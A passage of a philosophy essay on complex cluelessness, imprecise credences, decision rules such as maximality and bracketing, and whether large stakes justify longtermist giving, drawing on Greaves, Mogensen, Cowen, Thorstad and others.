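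Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Mogensen cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that it costs about $4,500 to save the life of a child under five this way. A child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years, and may have children. But parents may have fewer children when fewer die young, and Mogensen lists studies with conflicting findings on how far this offsets the lives saved. Even if we knew the effect on population, we would still have to decide whether it was good. More people put more strain on the natural world, but they may also produce more inventions. Greaves also worries that health services paid for by outsiders may make governments less inclined to provide their own. There are reasonable arguments on each side, and no plausible principle requires us to treat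 a claim as 50 per cent likely whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

The same questions arise about Cowen's smallpox remedies, because the better remedy also leaves more children alive.

### Acting on a set of probabilities

Greaves explores the idea that a rational person in this position has imprecise credences, a state of belief represented by a set of probability functions instead of one. The set includes every function that the evidence supports equally well. The set is like a committee whose members each hold definite probabilities but disagree with one another.

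In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) put numbers on an example of Mogensen's. You can give to the malaria charity or to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they do not. If you give to Make-A-Wish, the chance that resources run out is 0.3, so the expected value is 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50, or 6. If you give to the malaria charity, the chance ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 across the probability functions in your set, so the expected value ranges from 15 to −60. The malaria charity is better if the chance is below 0.36 and worse if it is above.

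You then need a rule for acting on the whole set. Greaves considers three.

| Rule | When an act is permissible | Verdict on the two donations |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | No alternative has higher expected value on every function | Both are permissible |
| Restrictive | No alternative has higher expected value on any function | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Definitely, if it does best on every function; definitely not, if some alternative beats it on each function; otherwise indeterminate | Indeterminate for both |

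Greaves's formal statement of the supervaluational rule repeats the liberal condition in its first clause, but her discussion requires the version in the table.

Greaves wants a rule that explains why these choices feel uncomfortable. The liberal rule makes the donor resemble Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not choose between two equally good options. Most of us would pick one without distress, so this rule doesn't explain the discomfort. The restrictive rule makes every option wrong, even though there may be nothing terrible about any of them. She finds the supervaluational rule the most promising, because under it the donor must do something definite even though what morality permits is indefinite.

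Mogensen argues from the liberal rule, which he calls the maximality rule. He thinks our evidence about the long run is so unclear that at least one function in a reasonable person's set will favour Make-A-Wish. Changing the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point might be enough to decide the comparison. If he is right, even somebody who cares only about doing the most good is permitted to give to either charity.

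The maximality rule permits some odd choices. Suppose somebody offers you two bets in quick succession. One wins $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse, so taking both guarantees you $5. If your probabilities for the claim range from below 0.4 to above 0.6, the rule permits you to refuse each bet and so miss the guaranteed $5. You can avoid this by planning ahead and comparing only the lowest expected value of each act, but you would then have to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. In the donation case, you would have to grant the wish, because 6 is better than −60. Mogensen claims only that he knows of no better rule overall. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, although he cannot find a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

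The rule also gives a troubling result in the beach case. Suppose the probabilities in the planners' set range from wind being one percentage point more likely than fog to fog being one point more likely than wind, and that the right beach would save 100,000 lives in either kind of weather. The expected advantage of beach A then ranges from −1,000 to +1,000 lives. Cowen's hundred civilians, who will die if the Allies land at beach B, shift that range to between −900 and +1,100. Because the range still includes negative and positive values, maximality permits landing at beach B, which kills the civilians. Lenman might welcome the same verdict about the dog, but it is much harder to accept about the civilians.

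### Does a larger benefit help?

Suppose an act has a direct benefit of 1, and the expected value of its side effects lies between −3 and +4, depending on which function in the set we use. These two figures are rival estimates of the average outcome, rather than best and worst outcomes that we could average. The total lies between −2 and +5, while doing nothing is worth 0, so neither option comes out better. The table shows what happens when the direct benefit is a thousand times larger.

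| Direct benefit | Expected value of side effects | Total | Does the act win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 to +4 | −2 to +5 | No |
| 1,000 | −3,000 to +4,000 | −2,000 to +5,000 | No |
| 1,000 | −300 to +400 | +700 to +1,400 | Yes |

Size therefore helps only if the uncertain effects grow more slowly than the benefit. Burch-Brown objects to Cowen in a footnote, worrying that larger actions may have comparably greater hidden consequences. This is probably true of malaria nets, since saving a thousand times as many children should have roughly a thousand times the effect on population. Some side effects might grow even faster. One foreign clinic will hardly change a government's health policy, but a thousand might lead it to stop building its own clinics. Others must eventually level off, such as the effect on the chance of a war, which cannot rise above one.

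Cowen has a better case for stopping the Manhattan bomber, because he thinks the explosion would probably make the long run worse too. Evidence of that kind could narrow the estimated side effects of stopping a bomber to between, say, −0.5 and +4 per unit of direct benefit. Stopping the bomber would then be better than not stopping him, however large the direct benefit. Someone who thinks the explosion might well lead to disarmament won't accept the narrower range. A higher death toll would not settle their disagreement with Cowen, which is about how seriously to take that possibility.

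### Three replies

A consequentialist can avoid these difficulties by insisting on precise credences, a reply that Greaves thinks may be correct. The consequentialist settles on one probability function, by whatever means, and maximises expected value. Cowen's remarks about betting odds suggest the same approach. If the planners think wind is even slightly more likely than fog, they should land at beach A. If they think the two are equally likely, they should choose based on the effect on the hundred civilians.

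But the evidence does not determine which function to choose. A doner who puts the chance of running out of resources at 0.35 must buy nets, and one who puts it at 0.37 must grant the wish, though neither could defend the difference. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in an online essay also called *Cluelessness*, says the objection to precise numbers is that they are arbitrary, not that we find them hard to choose. That arbitrariness is a real drawback. But maximality has a drawback too, since it permits the planners to ignore a hundred deaths, and it isn't obvious that this is the more reasonable response to poor evidence.

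Greaves also doubts that complex cluelessness is as troubling as it first seems. Her three conditions hold for choosing a job, having children, giving up caffeine and going to war. Most people make the everyday choices by judgment, and she suggests that someone paralysed by all of them would have something close to a mental illness. So either donors who hold back because of cluelessness are overreacting, or the three conditions don't explain what bothers them. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday life we understand how things work and have a record of success in similar cases, while we have neither for the total consequences of our acts. This explains why you can sensibly choose a job for its effects on your own life, but it doesn't help a consequentialist, who also has to count the job's effects on everyone else for the rest of history.

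The remaining reply would make matters worse for consequentialists. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases, arguing that supposedly simple cases often turn out to be complex. The old lady might tell her grandchildren about the stranger who helped her. They might grow up to be more generous and give to malaria charities, with all the uncertain effects that Greaves describes. No equally plausible story begins with the stranger walking past. If Yim is right, the evidence is hardly ever symmetrical enough for indifference reasoning to work.

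Friederich offers a looser test for simple cluelessness, which does not require the probabilities to match exactly. It counts cluelessness as simple if we have no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of either act would be substantially better. He points out that helping the old lady changes how likely you are to befriend her or fall in love with her son. His test allows for that difference, but perhaps not for any grandchildren, because even a minute effect on population or the risk of extinction could matter more than one safe crossing. It takes less uncertainty to outweigh a small upfront benefit than a large one.

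## Do large stakes justify acting for the far future?

### Firm ends and tentative means

Cowen ends his article with politics. He takes it as given that the distant future matters, which rules out discounting future welfare heavily. At 5 per cent a year, one life today would count for as much as 17,000 lives two centuries from now. Economists have reason to discount future money, because money invested now grows, but that is no reason to discount future well-being. Under big event consequentialism, we should then hold firmly to large ends, such as peace and reducing poverty. Our attachment to particular means should be "tentative, highly uncertain, and radically contingent", because we learn little about how to reach an end from knowing that it matters.

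This is why he compares political opinions to bets on a slightly crooked roulette wheel. Suppose your view has a 2 per cent chance of being right and each rival view has a 1.5 per cent chance. Your view is the best bet, but it is almost certainly wrong, and in Cowen's example acting on a wrong view might end civilisation. He asks how arrogant you should be about such a view, and concludes that we should be tolerant. He also hopes that people who share large goals and admit they don't know how to achieve them will find it easier to agree in principle.

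The example supports caution as well as tolerance. Cowen says we should choose the policies most likely to achieve important ends, but if acting on a wrong view brings disaster, even the view most likely to be right may be a bad one to act on. If acting on a right view gains 100 and acting on a wrong one loses 100, your view has an expected value of −96 and each rival −97, while a cautious compromise certain to lose 10 is far better than any of them.

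Cowen also draws a new argument for constitutional democracy from this. The rule of law restrains bad leaders, so less depends on who happens to be born, and a more predictable society makes it easier to choose good policies. He admits that the long-run effects of rules are also hard to predict. For example, nobody can say with confidence whether the United States would be more stable without the Electoral College. Rules also limit the good that one exceptional leader can do, so the argument works best if we have more to lose from bad leaders than to gain from good ones.

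Economic growth seems to be an end that suits this outlook. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* cites Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) for the idea that promoting growth may be the best way to ensure a good future. Promoting growth is also among the best things we can do in the short term. An economy that grows at 3 per cent a year for a century ends up more than two and a half times as large as one that grows at 2 per cent, so small improvements now can have large effects later. But growth usually comes with new technology. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) note in *The case for strong longtermism* that technological progress creates some risks of extinction while protecting us from others, so the evidence about growth is mixed too.

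### From a large benefit to a large future

Longtermism is the view that in many important choices, the best option is the one with the best effects on the far future. In a talk to students, Greaves (2020) tentatively argues that cluelessness supports this view, though one might expect the opposite. She thinks a malaria net's effects on the size of later generations, perhaps thousands of them, will probably outweigh the 60 or so years of life it may give a child, even in expectation. She cannot say whether those effects are good or bad. GiveWell now counts more side effects, such as insecticide resistance, but she thinks this reduces our ignorance only slightly.

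We could instead guess at everything the calculations omit. Greaves is uncomfortable with this. One donor might guess that a larger population is good and spend a fifth of their salary on increasing it, while another guesses the opposite and spends as much on reducing it. She prefers to "go longtermist". If most of the value of our acts lies in the far future, and we can't tell whether nets make that future better or worse, we should look for acts whose long-run effects are clearer. Her examples include reducing the risk of human extinction and improving long-lasting political institutions.

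Greaves and MacAskill defend a stronger view about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its money. They claim that any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which they define as everything from about a century onwards, and that it does much more good then than in the near future. They answer the worry that effects fade with time by pointing to persistent conditions, which the world will probably stay in for an extremely long time once it enters them. Extinction is the obvious example, so anything that changes its probability has a lasting effect.

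They calculate the value of finding the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres wide. The chance that one will hit the earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would reduce that risk by a twentieth. The search would therefore lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion, at a cost of at most $1.2 billion. The table shows the expected number of lives gained per $100 for different numbers of future people. It also includes their estimate for strengthening health systems against pandemics, and the near-term benefit of malaria nets.

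| $100 spent on | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^14 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Malaria nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

Their main estimate for the future is the largest, and it depends on some chance that humanity will settle space. The smallest assumes that about ten billion people live on earth each century for another million years. On that assumption, the nets do more good than either of the other projects.

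The reasoning behind these calculations resembles Cowen's point that a slight clue matters when the stakes are large. But his central case involves a large upfront benefit, since stopping the Manhattan bomber saves millions of people who are already alive. The asteroid search has a 1 in 300 billion chance of affecting whether humanity survives, and the same $1.2 billion could save 300,000 people from malaria at $4,000 a life. Cowen's article doesn't show that we should prefer the search. In his windstorm case everything else is equal, so the clue only has to break a tie, whereas the longtermist's clue has to outweigh a large benefit that we can clearly foresee. Most of the lives in the table also belong to people who would otherwise never exist, and many philosophers doubt that creating a life is as good as saving one. Someone can therefore accept all of Cowen's verdicts and still spend the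 money on malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and may be essential to their argument.

### Do attempts to help the far future backfire?

Friederich objects that aiming at the far future does not avoid complex cluelessness and can make it worse. He distinguishes sensitive from insensitive causes. If you help an old lady across the road and a child is later conceived as a result, your help is a sensitive cause, because countless small changes would have broken the connection. Flipping a light switch is a fairly insensitive cause, since it turns on the lamp whatever the weather or the mood of the people in the room. We can deliberately influence the distant future only through insensitive causes, and a medieval peasant probably had none available. We may have some if the risk of extinction is unusually high now, or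 if our generation will determine the values of later ones.

But acts that reliably have one effect often reliably have others. Research into cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight might reduce the harm from climate change, but it might also make politicians less determined to cut emissions, and so lead to more warming. Cutting nuclear stockpiles might tempt an enemy to strike first, and research on dangerous pathogens might cause the outbreak it was meant to prevent. Friederich thinks such conflicts are the norm in this field. He contrasts these cases with the malaria charity, which GiveWell has checked for side effects such as damage to local markets for nets. We cannot easily test the research on sunlight in the same way, because even a small trial might weaken the resolve to cut emissions.

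The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because GiveWell's studies do not measure how bed nets will affect the population in five hundred years. Friederich answers fears of overpopulation by pointing out that living standards have risen despite predictions of collapse. But Greaves also wonders whether a larger population makes extinction more likely, and a few decades of rising living standards cannot tell us whether it does.

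His examples also show that long-run projects can do harm, but not that the harm is as likely as the benefit. In the online discussion of Greaves's talk, one commenter could not tell such projects apart from PlayPumps, roundabouts that were supposed to pump water as children played on them but proved worse than the hand pumps they replaced. Another replied with suggestions from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, including reliable protective equipment and larger food stockpiles, and considered them good enough to count as positive even if they were not completely safe. Friederich allows for exceptions but says promising ones are surprisingly hard to find. Food stockpiles seem to be one, since it is hard to imagine how they would make extinction more likely.

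### How often does the far future decide?

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal longtermism, which the standard arguments establish, from a more expansive one. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. Thorstad argues for narrow limits on the claim that the best option is best because its expected long-run benefits exceed the short-run effects of every alternative.

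Thorstad grants that this may have been true in the 1990s, when the United States Congress funded the Space Guard Survey, a search for dangerous asteroids that cost about $70 million. Asteroids more than a kilometre wide hit the earth about once in 6,000 centuries. Suppose an undetected one would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and at least 10^13 people are still to come. If the survey removed that risk for a century, it saved about 1,700 lives in expectation, at $42,000 each. Thorstad's figure is $7 each, but this seems to leave out the low probability of an impact. On the corrected figure, the survey saves lives more cheaply than malaria nets only if the future holds more than about ten times as many people as he assumes. With 10^18 people, the cost falls to 42 cents a life.

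Thorstad argues that most decisions are less favourable to longtermism. The probability of large long-run effects may fall faster than their size grows, which he calls rapid diminution. If effects worth 10, 100 and 1,000 lives have probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, they add only 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 lives to the expected value, and still larger effects add less. In support, he cites research on how long the effects of historical events last. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the others in population, poverty or consumption. Such studies would not detect the changes that worried Lenman, because a city can regain its old population with entirely different people. Thorstad replies, citing Shiller, that a future with different people need not be better or worse.

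Possible benefits and harms may also cancel when we calculate expected value, which he calls washing out. We have little evidence about long-run effects and a poor record of predicting them, so we should move only a little from an initial view that treats good and bad effects as equally likely. In one model that he cites, we multiply a forecast by

D = 1 / (1 + noise variance / prior variance),

where the prior variance measures how widely we expected the true effects to vary before we saw the forecast. If the noise has ten times the standard deviation of the true effects, a forecast of a million lives shrinks to about 9,900. It does not shrink to nothing, so much depends on how noisy the forecasts are.

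Washing out assumes that our evidence is scarce. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that if the evidence is plentiful but conflicting, as in complex cluelessness, there may be no reason to centre our expectations on zero. If long-run effects wash out, we can compare options by their short-run effects. But if the expected value of the long-run effects ranges widely on both sides of zero, we may be unable to compare the options.

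The third limit is that we can choose only among options we are aware of. If attackers chase you into an alley, you are not at fault for not realizing that a weak pipe on the wall would spray them with steam. There may be seventeen children whose treatment for blindness, on exactly the right days, would transform the long-run future, but a donor who has never thought of treating those children then can only choose among the charities they know. Greaves and MacAskill can reply that research may uncover better options.

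Thorstad adds a dilemma about preventing extinction. If the risk is low, it is hard to find a catastrophe to prevent, and if it is high, another catastrophe will probably follow the one we prevent. With a 20 per cent risk in every century, humanity can expect to last only about five more centuries, which is far too short for the numbers in the table. Longtermists therefore need the risk to be high now and much lower later.

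### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Kollin, DiGiovanni and colleagues think our ignorance goes deeper than these estimates suggest. We know that the future could turn out, and our acts could affect it, in ways that have never occurred to us. We can add a "catchall" outcome for everything we have left out, but there is no principled way to decide how probable it is. They conclude that our credences should be very imprecise.

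For example, suppose the known effects of a project have an expected value of 100. We give the catchall a probability between 5 and 30 per cent and an expected value between −1,000 and 1,000. The project's overall expected value then ranges from −230 to 370, and more research into the known effects would leave most of that range in place.

Greaves and MacAskill do not think any plausible degree of imprecision would undermine their case. They also argue that if no current project is good enough, a society could fund research or save its money until a better one appears. To defeat their argument, a critic would have to show that no such project exists and that none will turn up. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. The critic's task is hard if further study would let us recognise a good project, but easier if further study would also miss the important considerations.

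A consequentialist might instead let unknown effects cancel, like the matching stories about the old lady. This seems reasonable if we know nothing about those effects. But we know that many well-meant projects have done harm for reasons nobody foresaw, and it is unclear how far that record applies to projects aimed at the next million years. The same uncertainty affects malaria nets, so it gives no reason to prefer them to such projects unless we may ignore distant effects.

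### Setting aside what we cannot judge

Bracketing is a proposal for doing so. Kollin and colleagues suggest that we set aside the beneficiaries for whom we can't tell which act is better, and choose by the effects on everyone else. In the donation example, each donation is clearly better for the child it helps, whether by preventing malaria or granting a wish, but we can't tell which is better for future generations. If we set future generations aside, donating to the malaria nets is better. Bracketing also correctly rules out the landing in the beach case, which maximality permitted even though it would kill a hundred civilians. We set aside everyone whose fate depends on wind or fog, and choose by the effect on the civilians.

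Cowen's short-horizon argument has a similar result. He sets aside the scenarios in which history goes on and its value is incalculable, and acts on the chance that it ends soon. Bracketing sets aside beneficiaries instead, so it doesn't depend on that chance. It can still take the future into account. If Cowen is right that a nuclear explosion would probably make the long run worse, that counts against the explosion. Bracketing favours near-term good only if we are clueless about the alternatives, as Kollin and colleagues believe we generally are. Greaves thinks it is tempting but wrong to ignore what we cannot estimate, and compares it to looking only under the lamppost because we cannot see into the dark.

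Artificial intelligence is a test case for several of these arguments. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance that it will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Each $100 would then be worth 100 lives even on their smallest estimate of the number of future lives, compared with 0.025 for malaria nets. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports these figures, but doubt that any reasonable assignment of probabilities would put the benefit as low as 0.001 lives per $100. Critics worry that the benefit might be negative. Friederich suggests that developing the technology first, to outcompete less careful rivals, could bring it about before anyone knows how to make it safe. Thorstad notes that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI to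 make the industry safer, and may have helped to fund dangerous systems. Bracketing may not settle the matter either. A commenter on a post about the proposal by Kollin and colleagues objected that AI might soon kill the people who receive the nets. Cowen does not discuss AI in his 2006 article, but he says that an unpredictable new technology such as genetic engineering would widen the uncertainty on both sides of a choice without weakening a definite reason to act. By that reasoning, unpredictability alone is no argument for or against developing AI.

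Bracketing can lead to a plainly worse choice if we set people aside one at a time. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit of welfare and gives 10 to either Bea or Cal, depending on an event whose probability we can't estimate. The other gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Bea and Cal the first option would have left out. The second option is certain to produce 20 units instead of 11, but we can't say which option is better for Bea or for Cal. If we set each of them aside, only Ann is left, and we choose the worse option. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that looks for the largest groups for which we can compare the options. Here the largest group is all three people, so we choose the second option.

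Even this version can rank options in a circle. In the following example, adapted from theirs, we again have no idea how likely the event is.

| Option | Ann | Bea, if the event happens | Bea, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We cannot tell which of A and B is better for Bea or overall, so we ignore the effects on her and choose A for Ann's sake. For the same reason, we choose B over C. But C is certain to be better than A for Bea, by more than Ann would lose, so we choose C over A. Somebody who starts with A might therefore swap it for C, pay a little to swap C for B, and pay again to get A back.

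Kollin and colleagues reply that we should compare whole plans. We first discard any plan that requires a choice we can already see is worse overall, then apply bracketing to the rest. This prevents the losses, since nobody would follow a plan that ends with A and a smaller bank balance. But the choice between two options can then depend on a third that we do not take. If only A and B are available, we choose A. If C is also available, we discard A because C is certain to have a higher total, and then choose B over C for Ann's sake.
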